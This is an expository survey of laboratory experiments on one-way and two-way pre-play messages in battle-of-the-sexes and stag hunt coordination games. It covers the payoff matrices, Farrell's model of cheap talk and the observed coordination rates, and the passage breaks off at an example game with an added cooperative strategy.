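# One-way and two-way messages before play in stag hunt and battle-of-the-sexes experiments

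## The two games and the kinds of message

In a coordination game, each player does best by fitting their choice to the other's, and there is more than one way to do so. Two people who want to meet but have not agreed on a place are playing one. Since 1989, experimental economists have paid volunteers to play small coordination games in laboratories, in some sessions letting them announce beforehand what they intend to do. These announcements aren't binding, but they often change what people do, and the kind that works best depends on the game. In battle of the sexes, the players disagree about which meeting place is better. *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989) reports that an announcement from only one player worked best in its experiment. In stag hunt, the players agree on the best outcome, but each fears that the other will let them down.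 The same team's *Communication in coordination games* (1992) reports that announcements from both players worked best there. Researchers have since begun to test pairs of AI agents in similar games.

Both games belong to a family that the economist Thomas Schelling made prominent in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). According to the Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on his work, Schelling turned from zero-sum games such as chess, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, to the much larger class of situations that mix common and conflicting interests.

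### Battle of the sexes

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, retell the usual story. Pat and Chris, at separate workplaces, must each decide whether to spend the evening at a prize fight or at the opera. Both would rather be together than apart, but Pat would rather they met at the fight and Chris would rather they met at the opera. With the payoffs that Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, gives the game, and Pat's payoff first in each cell, it looks like this:

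| | Chris: fight | Chris: opera |
|---|---|---|
| **Pat: fight** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Pat: opera** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is the best available, given what the other is doing. Both players going to the fight is an equilibrium. If Chris is going, Pat gets 2 by going too and 0 by going elsewhere, and if Pat is going, Chris gets 1 by going too and 0 otherwise. The same check shows that both going to the opera is another equilibrium.

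In the third equilibrium, both players randomise. Suppose Pat goes to the fight with probability *p*. Chris then expects *p* × 1 from choosing the fight and (1 − *p*) × 2 from choosing the opera. Chris is willing to randomise only if these are equal, and *p* = 2(1 − *p*) gives *p* = 2/3. By the same calculation, Chris must go to the opera with probability 2/3. They meet at the fight with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and at the opera with the same probability, so they meet in 4/9 of cases. In another 4/9, each goes alone to their own favourite, and in the remaining 1/9, each goes alone to the other's favourite. Pat's expected payoff is 2/9 × 2 + 2/9 × 1 = 2/3, and so is Chris's. That is less than the 1 that either would get by always meeting at the other's favourite.

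This poor outcome is hard to dismiss because either of the better equilibria gives the players different roles (one gets 2, the other 1), and the rules don't determine who gets which. Crawford (1998) points out in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that the labels "fight" and "opera" hide this difficulty. Evolutionary game theorists instead use "Hawk" for playing towards one's own favourite and "Dove" for playing towards the other's. With these labels Pat and Chris face the same game, and they meet only if one plays Hawk and the other Dove. Two people who reason alike will tend to make the same choice and so fail to meet. If both play Hawk independently with the same probability *p*, they meet with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. To do better, they need some way to take different roles, which economists call symmetry-breaking.

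Without messages, people seem to play close to the mixed equilibrium. Crawford's lecture reports that when people first play games like this one, their overall choice frequencies differ systematically from the equilibrium frequencies but are fairly close to them, and that players do somewhat better on average than the equilibrium predicts.

### Stag hunt

The second game takes its story from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but a hunter who sees a hare run past can leave and catch it, and the others then lose the deer. The payoffs below come from a 1990 paper by the game theorist Robert Aumann. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) used the same payoffs, multiplied by ten, in one of its experiments.

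| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **First hunter: hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A hunter who goes after hares alone gets 8 rather than 7 because nobody is competing for them. It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, since switching to hare would lower a player's payoff from 9 to 8, and for both to hunt hare, since switching to stag would lower it from 7 to 0. Both players prefer the stag equilibrium, which game theorists call payoff-dominant because it gives each of them more. The players also don't need different roles, since both should do the same thing.

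The trouble is the 0. Suppose a hunter thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability *q*. Stag then has an expected payoff of 9*q*. Hare has an expected payoff of 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*), or 7 + *q*. Stag is worth playing only if 9*q* is at least 7 + *q*, that is, if *q* is at least 7/8. A hunter who is 80% sure of the partner should still go for hare, because stag is worth 7.2 and hare 7.8. The threshold is so high because choosing stag gains only 1 when the partner comes along and loses 7 when the partner does not. (At exactly 7/8 a hunter is indifferent, which gives this game a mixed equilibrium as well, though Crawford sets it aside as having little to do with how people behave.)

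Joint hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, this means that hare is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose stag or hare. Against such a partner, the expected payoff is 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from hare. A finer measure is the "basin of attraction" of stag, the highest probability of the partner choosing hare at which stag is still a best reply. In Aumann's game it is 1/8. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) collected the data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments without messages, and the smallest basin in any of them was also 1/8.

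Theorists have disagreed about whether payoff dominance or risk dominance should take priority. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out both ideas in a 1988 book and gave priority to payoff dominance. Charness quotes Harsanyi writing in 1995 that Aumann's arguments had since persuaded him to use risk dominance alone. The evidence does not fully support either position. In Dal Bó and colleagues' pooled data from 970 subjects, most people chose stag by the eighth round in both treatments where stag was risk-dominant. Where the basin of stag was between 0.1 and 0.5, the share choosing stag ranged from 0% to 90% and generally rose with the size of the basin.

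The payoff gap between the good and the bad equilibrium also affects choices. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) compares two games with identical basins but different gaps. In the first round, 81% chose stag in the game with the larger gap and 64% in the other; by round 75, 88% and 50% did. *To Catch a Stag* (Jagau, 2024) separates the basin and the gap experimentally and finds that each has its own effect on choices. The 7/8 is therefore best read as the confidence a payoff-maximising player needs to hunt stag, rather than as a forecast that everyone will hunt hare.

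Without messages, though, most pairs in Aumann's game ended up both choosing hare. Over ten rounds in Charness's laboratory, 60% of pairings did so, while 17% reached joint stag and 23% mismatched. Across the three versions of stag hunt that he ran, the share of players choosing stag fell from 55–60% in the first two rounds to 35–40% in the last two. The players in this game lack assurance, meaning enough confidence in each other to take the better but riskier action.

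Failure therefore looks different in the two games. A failed pair in battle of the sexes has mismatched and both players get nothing, whereas a failed pair in stag hunt has often matched on the worse outcome. A coordination rate for stag hunt means little unless one knows whether it counts any pure-strategy equilibrium or only joint stag. In Charness's experiment, 77% of pairings reached a pure-strategy equilibrium, far above the 4/9 that the mixed equilibrium gives in battle of the sexes, but 17% reached joint stag.

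### Messages that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and leaves the payoffs in the matrix unchanged. Farrell and Rabin argue that such talk can still matter. If people respond to what they hear by acting differently, they change what everyone earns.

The experiments mostly use two protocols. With one-way messages, only one player, the sender, announces an intended action before play. With two-way messages, both players do, normally at the same time so that neither can react to the other's announcement before making their own. Two-way messages may be exchanged over several rounds. Cooper and colleagues tried one round of one-way messages, and both one and three rounds of two-way messages. In many designs, the only possible messages are the names of the actions. Others allow free conversation, which is closer to ordinary life but makes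 it harder to tell which part of the conversation affected play.

Suppose that in battle of the sexes only Pat can send a message, and Pat announces "fight". If Chris believes it, Chris gets 1 by going to the fight and 0 by going to the opera, so Chris goes to the fight. Pat expects this and so has reason to go too. Farrell and Rabin call an announcement self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out when the listener believes it. The message also breaks the symmetry between the players, giving the better role to whichever player was chosen to speak. If both announce at once, and Pat says "fight" while Chris says "opera", the messages don't settle where to go. Farrell and Rabin liken this deadlock to two pedestrians stepping the same way to let each other pass.

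In stag hunt, a second message does no such harm. If both hunters announce "stag", their messages agree, and each has heard something reassuring from the other. After a one-way message, only the receiver has heard anything, and the sender must trust that the receiver was convinced. An announcement of "stag" is also self-committing, but Aumann doubted that it could carry any information. It is not self-signaling, because even a hunter who plans to take hares would like the partner to believe it. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) found some support for his doubt.

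None of this follows from the definition of equilibrium, though it sounds like common sense. Suppose Chris has decided to ignore whatever Pat says. Pat then has no reason to prefer one message to another and may as well pick words at random. But if Pat's words are random, they contain no information, and Chris is right to ignore them. Neither can gain by changing course alone, so this is an equilibrium, which game theorists call "babbling." MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) lecture notes state that every cheap-talk game has one. So adding messages never removes a bad outcome from the list of possible equilibria. Two hunters can still both hunt hare whatever they announce, and Pat and Chris can still miss each other five times in nine after talking.

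When a game has too many equilibria, game theorists usually add conditions, called refinements, to rule out the implausible ones. Crawford explains in his survey that the standard refinements do not help here because they work from payoffs, and cheap-talk messages have no direct effect on payoffs. Farrell and Rabin think the babbling equilibrium is absurd for people who share a language, because such people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to mislead.

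Crawford's lecture assumes that players understand messages literally, and concentrates on equilibria in which messages are informative. In battle of the sexes with a one-way message, the prediction is then that the sender announces their own preferred outcome and the receiver goes along. In stag hunt, even under these assumptions, there are two possible equilibria with either one-way or two-way messages. Players may announce stag and hunt it, or announce hare and hunt that. Equilibrium theory therefore leaves open whether messages help players coordinate on stag and which kind helps more, so experiments are needed to find out.

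### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments follow a design described in Crawford's survey. The experimenters explain the rules publicly to a group of people, usually students, so that everyone knows that everyone else knows them. They then pair the participants at random and anonymously, have each pair play the game once, tell both players what happened, and pair them again with new partners. Repetition lets people learn how the game works and what others tend to do. Changing partners keeps them from building a relationship in which a player might choose stag in one round to earn trust for later rounds. Players communicate by computer or on paper, and only in the form that the protocol allows. Because behaviour takes time to settle, researchers testing an equilibrium prediction often look only at the later rounds. The main figures from the 1992 stag hunt experiment, for example,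 come from the last 11 of 22 rounds.

Charness's sessions in Barcelona usually had 12 or 18 students, who sat at desks with dividers between them and played ten rounds. The actions had the neutral names A and B. Before each round, the experimenters drew the senders afresh and gave each of them a slip reading "I intend to play [A or B]", while receivers got a blank slip. Everyone had the same black pen, so nobody could see who was sending. The experimenters collected the slips and passed on the messages before both players marked their choices on a form. Participants were not told that they were re-matched within fixed groups of six. Charness kept the groups separate because players who meet influence one another's later choices, and he wanted observations that he could treat as independent.

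Experimenters pay participants according to the payoffs in the matrix, so that a 9 is worth more to them than an 8. This usually means money in proportion to points, but some experimenters, including the 1992 team, instead used points as chances of winning a fixed prize. They did this because calculations like the 7/8 threshold assume a player who cares only about the expected payoff, and a player who dislikes risk would want even more confidence before hunting stag. A lottery should in theory remove the effect of that dislike. Dal Bó and colleagues found that using a lottery made no consistent difference to how often people chose stag, which suggests that ordinary risk aversion is not why they choose hare.

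The matching rule may matter more. In the 1992 experiment each participant met every other participant twice, whereas Clark and colleagues never paired the same two people more than once. Among stag hunts with a basin of 1/5, Dal Bó and colleagues observed more stag in experiments where a given pair could expect to meet more often. Two laboratories can therefore run the same matrix and get different rates of joint stag even without messages, so the safest comparisons are between treatments within a single experiment.

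## The 1989 battle-of-the-sexes experiment

Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross published their battle-of-the-sexes experiment in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 1989. They compared how subjects played with no messages beforehand, after one-way messages, after one round of two-way messages and after three rounds of two-way messages.

According to Deloche (2004), in *Game theory and history of economic thought*, the team used the usual random, anonymous pairing and paid participants in lottery tickets, as in 1992. Changing partners matters in this game because two people who know they will meet again can take turns getting the better outcome, while strangers who meet only once have to settle who yields in that single play. Players could also say nothing. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, report that 27% of players stayed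 silent when both could speak and 5% did when only one could.

The same team used a battle of the sexes again in a later experiment, described in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1993). A match paid 600 points to the player who preferred it and 200 to the other, and a mismatch paid nothing. Dividing by 200 gives payoffs of 3, 1 and 0, which Ellingsen and Östling also use for the game. Calculations with these numbers apply to the 1989 data only if the 1989 game had the same three-to-one ratio.

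### How often pairs matched

Crawford's survey gives the coordination rates. The last column of the table converts them into the average payoff per player, assuming that one player earns 3 and the other earns 1 when they coordinate.

| Messages | Coordination rate | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 0.82 |
| Two-way, one round | 55% | 1.10 |
| Two-way, three rounds | 63% | 1.26 |
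| One-way | 95% | 1.90 |

When only one player could send a message, the pair almost always matched on the outcome that player preferred. Pairs matched less often when both players could send messages. These pairs still matched more often than pairs with no messages, but even after three rounds of messages they failed to match in more than a third of plays.

The figure for play without messages is less certain than the others. Ellingsen and Östling agree with Crawford on 95% for one-way messages and 55% for a single two-way round, but they put the rate without messages at 48%. They describe their figures as averages over several rounds, whereas Crawford's may come only from the later rounds. One-way messages raised the rate by a similar amount on either baseline, 54 points on Crawford's figures and 47 on Ellingsen and Östling's, but the gain from a single two-way round falls by half, from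 14 points to 7.

Both baseline matching rates are higher than the mixed equilibrium predicts. With payoffs of 3 and 1, each player in that equilibrium plays for their own favourite with probability 3/4, so they match in 2 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 37.5%, of plays. Deloche reports that participants played for their favourite less often than this and matched more often. The second result follows from the first if everyone plays for their favourite with the same probability *p*, because the matching rate is then 2*p*(1 − *p*), which rises as *p* falls from 3/4 towards 1/2. A matching rate of 41% corresponds to a *p* of about 71%, and a rate of 48% to a *p* of 60%.

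The formula cannot give more than one half. Both two-way rates are above that, which suggests that the announcements helped some pairs take different roles, even though many others ended in deadlock.

### Farrell's model of two-way messages

Two years before the experiment appeared, Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, worked out how far simultaneous announcements could help in a game of this kind. His players were two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. If both enter, they lose money, and if neither does, they earn nothing. If only one enters, it earns the most, but the other also gains a little. Rasmusen (2001), in his teaching notes on the paper, *Notes on Item 30*, calls this last assumption crucial but rather special, since one would ordinarily expect a firm that stays out to earn zero whatever its rival does. He suggests the assumption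 would make sense if the firms also compete in another market and entering this one raises the rival's costs there. Without the assumption, a firm would earn nothing by letting the other have the market.

Farrell lets the firms announce "In" or "Out" before they decide. If one says "In" and the other "Out", both do what they announced. After any other pair of announcements, they try again if there is another round, and otherwise play as though nobody had spoken. Crawford points out that this rule depends on a common language, because without one the announcements would have no literal meaning for the players to act on. To represent the difficulty of symmetry-breaking, Farrell also assumes that players in identical positions use identical strategies, so each firm can only randomise its announcement and hope that the other announces the opposite.

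The same reasoning applies to Pat and Chris. Let *H* be the payoff from matching on one's own favourite and *L* the payoff from matching on the other player's favourite. A mismatch is worth nothing. Let *v* be each player's expected payoff if the current round of announcements fails, and let *q* be the probability that Chris announces Chris's own favourite.

If Pat announces Pat's favourite, the announcements agree when Chris yields, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. Pat's expected payoff is then (1 − *q*)*H* + *qv*. If Pat instead announces Chris's favourite, they agree when Chris insists, and Pat expects *qL* + (1 − *q*)*v*. Pat is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which requires

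*q* = (*H* − *v*)/(*H* + *L* − 2*v*).

Putting this value of *q* back into either expression gives what a player expects at the start of the round:

new *v* = (*HL* − *v*²)/(*H* + *L* − 2*v*).

Without messages, the mixed equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff of *v* = *HL*/(*H* + *L*). Putting this value into the formula gives the payoff with one round of messages, putting the result back in gives the payoff with two, and so on. A match pays the two players *H* + *L* in total and a mismatch pays nothing, so the coordination rate is always 2*v*/(*H* + *L*).

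With *H* = 3 and *L* = 1, each player's expected payoff without messages is 0.75, and the players match 37.5% of the time. With one round of announcements before play, each player announces their own favourite with probability 2.25/2.5, or 0.9. The announcements agree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of plays, and the players then match. In the other 82% they fall back on the mixed equilibrium and match 37.5% of the time, so they match in 18% + 30.75%, or 48.75%, of all plays.

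A second round raises the rate only to 49.98%, and no number of rounds takes it past 50%. The reason becomes visible if one subtracts the new *v* from *L*:

*L* − new *v* = (*L* − *v*)²/(*H* + *L* − 2*v*).

As long as *v* starts below *L*, the right-hand side is positive, so *v* never reaches *L*, but it gets close quickly. The gap is 0.25 without messages, 0.025 after one round and 0.0003 after two. In the limit each player expects *L*, which is what they would get by always giving way, and the coordination rate is 2*L*/(*H* + *L*). That rate is below 100% whenever *H* is larger than *L*, so, as Farrell concluded, cheap talk cannot achieve complete coordination if the game contains even a small amount of conflict.

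Extra rounds help so little because they make players more stubborn. A player who yields to an insistent partner gets *L* for certain instead of *v*, so the closer *v* is to *L*, the less the player gains by yielding now. In this example, a player insists 90% of the time with one round left, 98.8% with two left, and 99.98% with three left. Pairs who know they have three rounds should therefore almost never agree in the first, agree about one time in forty in the second, and reach nearly all their agreements in the last.

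### How well the model fits

Crawford describes the 1989 results as very close to predictions based on Farrell's analysis. The model correctly predicts that two-way messages help, that three rounds help more than one, and that neither comes near full coordination. The numbers fit less well if the payoffs were 3 and 1. In that case, the model predicts coordination rates of 37.5% without messages, 48.75% with one round and 50% with three, while Crawford reports 41%, 55% and 63%. The two extra rounds should have added little more than one percentage point, but they added eight. The 63% rate is also above the model's limit for any number of rounds.

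The model's predictions would be closer to the experimental results if the conflict were milder. With match payoffs of 2 and 1, the model predicts about 44% coordination without messages, 62% after one round and just under 67% after three. However many rounds are allowed, the model can reach the observed 63% only if *H* is at most about 2.2 times *L*.

If the ratio was three to one, the participants must have broken at least one of Farrell's assumptions. They may not have looked ahead. If people treat each of three rounds as the last and insist with probability 0.9 every time, each round settles 18% of the pairs still undecided, so about 45% agree by the end. If the remaining pairs then play the mixed equilibrium, the overall rate is 65.5%, which is much closer to 63% than Farrell's figure is. But this doesn't explain why a single round produced 55%, and other patterns of behaviour could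 produce the same total. A record of when pairs agreed would be a better test, because short-sighted players would often settle in the first round and Farrell's players almost never would.

Silence is another possibility. Farrell's players must announce an action, but more than a quarter of participants in the two-way treatment announced nothing. When one player names their favourite and the other is silent, the exchange resembles a one-way message, and the silent player can give way without having said so. If people chose silence independently of their partners, about 39% of pairs would have had exactly one speaker. These pairs probably matched less often than pairs in the one-way treatment. Had they matched 95% of the time, they would have contributed 37 percentage points of the overall 55% match rate, and the remaining pairs would have matched in only 29% of plays, well below the rate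 without messages.

The fallback may also be wrong. Ellingsen and Östling accept that the symmetric mixed equilibrium makes some sense for battle of the sexes without messages, but they doubt that people new to a game generally play an equilibrium, because rational reasoning alone does not lead them to one. They and Crawford, in his later *Let's talk it over* (2017), replace the equilibrium assumption with a level-k model, in which each player best responds to a partner assumed to reason one step less. Changing the fallback also changes Farrell's arithmetic. If pairs match 48% of the time without messages, each player already expects 0.96, which is so close to *L* that hardly anyone should yield in the announcements. The model then predicts that messages raise the match rate by less than two percentage points. The observed gain was small, but several times larger than that.

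### Why one speaker does better

When only one player sends a message, no other message can conflict with it, and the receiver does best to follow it. Charness observes that the outcome then depends on which player is chosen to send the message.

Farrell gave a more careful version of this argument in 1988, which Crawford summarises. One player suggests what everyone should do, and the others believe the suggestion if it would be rational for everyone to follow it. Farrell thought that assuming the players reach an equilibrium would beg the question, so he assumed only that their choices are rationalizable, meaning that each does the best they can given some belief about the others that is consistent with everyone's being rational. He showed that if the largest payoff the speaker could get from rationalizable play is available in some equilibrium, the speaker must get it. In battle of the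 sexes that payoff is *H*, which the speaker gets when the pair match on the speaker's favourite, so the model predicts that every pair will match there. Coordination in the experiment was within five percentage points of perfect, so this prediction was much more accurate than the one for three rounds of two-way messages.

The one-way treatment, however, both lets one player send a message and singles that player out. Being singled out may matter even without a message, as the 1993 experiment indicates. There, one player could either take a certain payoff or give it up and play battle of the sexes. Game theorists had argued that giving up the certain payoff should work as a signal, by reasoning called forward induction. If Pat turns down a sure 2 to play a game with match payoffs of 3 and 1, Pat must be hoping for the 3, and Chris should work this out and accept the 1. Cooper and colleagues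 found that the option changed how people played, but their results gave only limited support to forward induction. They concluded that part of the effect came from offering the option to only one player, which made one of the two outcomes stand out.

If being offered an outside option can help two people take different roles, perhaps being named as the sender can too. None of the four treatments in 1989 singled out one player without also giving that player a message to send, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 95% was due to the message and how much to the role. Either way, the explanation of the contrast with two-way messages still holds. Letting both players announce at once puts them back in identical positions, because Chris can argue for the opera just as Pat can argue for the fight.

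This also means that timing may matter more than the number of speakers. If Chris hears Pat's announcement before replying, Chris can agree to it, and both can send a message without causing the deadlock. Deloche argues that announcements made in turn work better than simultaneous ones in this game, but his evidence is eleven letters between the nineteenth-century economists Léon Walras and Antoine-Augustin Cournot. A single correspondence can illustrate the idea, but it can't replace a controlled comparison because historians can't observe how it would have gone with different timing.

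### What the receiver gives up

Almost all the gain from one-way messages goes to the sender, and the receiver may gain nothing. If match payoffs are 3 and 1 and all the matches in the one-way treatment fall on the sender's favourite, the sender earns 2.85 on average and the receiver 0.95. Without messages, each player earns an average of 0.82 using Crawford's figure for the coordination rate, or 0.96 using Ellingsen and Östling's.

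A receiver would earn more with two-way messages, which give each player 1.10 after one round and 1.26 after three. But the pair would earn much less in total, 2.52 after three rounds compared with 3.80 with a single sender. (With match payoffs of 2 and 1, the receiver would earn about the same from one-way messages as from three two-way rounds.) Much of the disagreement over which protocol to use goes away if the players choose it before they know their roles. When a coin toss decides who speaks, each can expect 1.90, more than in any other treatment. Their payoffs are still unequal in any particular play, but neither has a better claim to the speaker's role.

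Receivers nearly always accepted the unequal outcome, but people don't do so in every game. Crawford's survey also covers an experiment by John Van Huyck, Ann Gillette and Raymond Battalio in which neither player could speak and both got a public suggestion about which equilibrium to play. When the suggested equilibrium was efficient and treated the players alike, 98% of plays reached it, compared with 40% without a suggestion. When it was unfair, the rate was 16%. The games differ, so the gap between that 16% and the 95% in the 1989 experiment does not show that people accept inequality more readily from a partner than from an experimenter. In battle of the sexes, an unhappy receiver has unusually little reason to refuse the sender's proposal, since both pure equilibria are unequal and refusing usually means that both players get nothing.

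### A reading without equilibrium

In Farrell's account of two-way messages, deadlock arises by chance. Both players randomise with the right probabilities, and on most occasions both happen to insist. Costa-Gomes (2002), in *A suggested interpretation of some experimental results on preplay communication*, analyses the same data but allows the players to be mistaken about each other. He starts from a 1994 model by Matthew Rabin, built on ideas close to rationalizability. Pat may insist on the fight because Pat expects Chris to give in, while Chris insists on the opera because Chris expects Pat to. Each responds sensibly to what they expect, but at least one of them is wrong about the other.

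The theory is too permissive to predict exactly how often people will match. Rabin instead derived lower bounds on what players can expect to earn if they may talk for as long as they like, and Crawford describes these bounds as a generalisation of Farrell's result for unlimited rounds. The 1989 participants had only one or three rounds of talk, so Costa-Gomes extended the model to limited talk by adding restrictions based on how people in the experiments behaved. In an early version of the paper, which Crawford's survey describes, he assumed that players insist only on equilibria that are efficient and "fair" in some sense that their information allows them to recognise. This was approximately true of the participants. He also used the data from all the plays instead of only the late ones, which he could do because the theory doesn't assume equilibrium.

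Costa-Gomes found the results generally consistent with both Rabin's model and his own extension of it. With match payoffs of 3 and 1, the 63% coordination rate after three rounds gives players an average of 1.26. This contradicts Farrell's calculation, under which each player should earn just under 1, but it is compatible with Rabin's approach, which only sets a lower bound on what players can expect. The agreement is less impressive because a lower bound rules out far fewer results than an exact prediction does, and because Costa-Gomes chose some of his restrictions after seeing the behaviour. In favour of his reading, the same model also fits a set of bargaining experiments by Alvin Roth and co-workers, in which people negotiated freely instead of choosing from a short list of announcements. Farrell's formula does not cover conversations of that kind.

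## The 1992 stag hunt experiment

Two-way messages cause problems in battle of the sexes because each player wants to announce a different outcome. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross also tested messages in games where both players prefer the same equilibrium, and published the results as *Communication in coordination games* in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1992. They compared play without messages, after one-way messages and after two-way messages in two types of game. One was a plain stag hunt with a safe action and a risky one, and the other had an extra action that they called a cooperative strategy. The usual summary, that two-way messages work best when players agree on the best outcome, comes from the plain stag hunt, and the results from the other game were less clear-cut.

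### The simple game

Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination failure in the laboratory, give these payoffs for the simple game, in points:

| | Second player: stag | Second player: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: stag** | 1,000, 1,000 | 0, 800 |
| **First player: hare** | 800, 0 | 800, 800 |

A hare hunter gets 800 whatever the partner does and so, unlike in Aumann's version, gains nothing by falsely announcing "stag." This should make the announcement easier to believe.

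If the partner hunts stag with probability *q*, stag has an expected payoff of 1,000*q*, so it is worth choosing only if *q* is at least 0.8. Joint hare is again the risk-dominant equilibrium, since stag has an expected payoff of only 500 against a partner who is equally likely to hunt stag or hare.

According to Crawford, virtually no pairs reached joint stag without messages, 53% did with one-way messages and 90% with two-way messages. Ellingsen and Östling give 0%, 53% and 91%. Crawford credits his figures to a 1994 book chapter by the same four economists, while Ellingsen and Östling credit theirs to the 1992 article, but the figures are so close that they almost certainly describe the same data. In their own abstract, the four economists make the stronger claim that two-way messages always led to the payoff-dominant equilibrium. That can't be true of every play if the rate was 90%, but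 it may describe where play settled.

The design, as well as the payoffs, probably contributed to the near-zero rate without messages. Players kept changing partners, and Devetag and Ortmann argue that this makes efficient outcomes less likely. They cite a 2001 stag hunt experiment by Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton, in which 60% of first-round choices were stag when players kept the same partner throughout, compared with 30% when partners changed. Cooper and colleagues' participants had little chance to earn a partner's trust through play, so they had to rely more on messages.

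The gap of 37 percentage points between one-way and two-way messages is also less certain than one might expect from the number of plays. Ellingsen and Östling note that behaviour varied substantially between sessions, and they infer that events in the early rounds affected later choices. If so, a few early disappointments could shift a whole session towards hare, and many of its plays would reflect the same bad start.

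### Why one announcement is often not enough

Suppose that Ann can send a message and Ben can't, and that Ann announces "stag". This gives Ben some evidence about what she will do, but how strong it must be to convince him depends on what he thought before. If he thought Ann was equally likely to hunt stag or hare, he becomes 80% confident that she will hunt stag only if a stag hunter is at least four times as likely as a hare hunter to send that message. If he thought the chance of stag was only 20%, the message must be at least sixteen times as likely to come from a stag hunter as from a hare hunter. If the message convinces him, his best choice is to hunt stag.

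Ann has heard nothing from Ben. She knew before she spoke that he might prefer a safe 800, and she has since learned only that he received her message. She should hunt stag, as she announced, only if she is at least 80% sure that he will too. Small doubts can bring her below that level. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that Ben believes her, and an 85% chance that he hunts stag if he does. If he hunts hare whenever he doesn't believe her, the chance that he hunts stag is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%, so Ann should hunt hare despite her announcement.

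Ben can follow the same reasoning. He may think that Ann meant what she said but still expect her to become too worried to follow through, so his own confidence may drop below 80%. Blume and Ortmann (2007) argue more generally in *The effects of costless pre-play communication* that a message in a risky game has to reassure the listener about the speaker's intentions and the speaker that the message will work. Doing both is harder when the equilibrium is riskier.

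If only Ann can send a message, she has to guess whether it convinced Ben. If both announce "stag" at the same time, each has direct evidence of what the other intends, because each proposed the stag before hearing from the other. Neither can be certain how the other took the message.

A second message can also warn a player. If Ann says "stag" and Ben says "hare", Ann can switch to hare and collect 800. If only Ann could send a message, she wouldn't learn of Ben's plan until she had played stag and got nothing. With two-way messages, a player can therefore announce "stag" at very little risk and play it only if the partner has announced it too.

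People seem to use messages in roughly this way. In Clark and colleagues' two-way treatment with the same payoffs, players chose stag more than 96% of the time when both had announced it, and hare about 80% of the time after any other pair of announcements. These results don't show what the same people would have done with a one-way message, since hearing "hare" is more discouraging than hearing nothing.

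The idea also has some theoretical support. According to Ellingsen and Östling, Andreas Blume proved in a 1998 paper that two-way messages can do better than one-way messages in games with this kind of risk. His proof assumes that players give the words a little weight from the start. For example, a player who would otherwise be indifferent between stag and hare might lean towards stag when both players have announced it.

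### Why one speaker was enough in battle of the sexes

Pairs in battle of the sexes coordinated 95% of the time, even though the sender there also hears nothing from the receiver. The sender needs less confidence in the receiver than in stag hunt. Suppose the match payoffs are 3 and 1, and Pat has announced "fight". Pat gets 3 if both go to the fight and 1 if both go to the opera, so Pat should go to the fight if there seems to be at least a 25% chance that Chris will be there. Chris gets 1 if both go to the fight and 3 if both go to the opera, so Chris needs to be at least 75% sure that Pat will do as announced.

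| Confidence needed to act on a one-way message | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes, with match payoffs of 3 and 1 | 25% | 75% |
| The simple stag hunt | 80% | 80% |

The receivers in the two games need about the same amount of confidence in the sender, but the sender needs less confidence in the receiver in battle of the sexes than in the stag hunt. (With match payoffs of 2 and 1, the battle-of-the-sexes figures become 33% for Pat and 67% for Chris.) Pat should carry out the announcement even if Chris seems more likely than not to ignore it. Chris knows this and so has good reason to believe Pat. In the stag hunt, Ann needs as much confidence in Ben as he needs in her. Ben knows this, so he has less reason to believe her.

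Farrell's 1988 theory of a single speaker does not allow for this difference. Joint stag gives the speaker 1,000, the largest possible payoff in the stag hunt, so the theory implies that every pair should reach it after a one-way message. Its prediction was nearly right for battle of the sexes, but here it is 47 percentage points too high. Ellingsen and Östling object that this approach makes one-way messages work too well in stag hunts. Farrell assumes that the speaker will be believed, so Ann's doubts never arise.

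Players who chose stag had little room for error. If senders chose stag in 66% of plays and both players did in 53%, senders' average payoff from stag was 1,000 × 53/66, or about 800, the same as they would have got from hare. At that rate, stag paid senders better than hare only if receivers chose hare against it in fewer than about 13% of all plays, and the same limit applied to receivers. The 53% figure doesn't show whether senders or receivers were more likely to choose hare.

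With two-way messages, both players chose stag in 90% of plays, so players on each side chose it at least 90% of the time. Someone who always chose stag against such partners could expect a payoff of at least 900. Experience should therefore have encouraged players with two-way messages to keep choosing stag in the later rounds. With one-way messages, it could have encouraged either choice, depending on how often their partners chose stag. This could help explain why results differed between sessions with the same rules.

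### Adding a cooperative strategy

The other type of game came from an experiment the team had published in 1990. Devetag and Ortmann explain that six games in that experiment had three actions and contained the same small stag hunt. The third action was dominated, meaning that another action paid more whatever the partner did. The team called it cooperative because, in four of the six games, two players who both chose it would have earned more than in either equilibrium. The 1990 experiment had no messages. Few players chose dominated actions, and players did not always reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

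The table gives an invented example that adds such an action to the simple stag hunt. It lists only one player's payoffs because the game is symmetric.

| Your action | Partner: stag | Partner: hare | Partner: cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Hare** | 800 | 800 | 1,200 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 0 | 1,100 |

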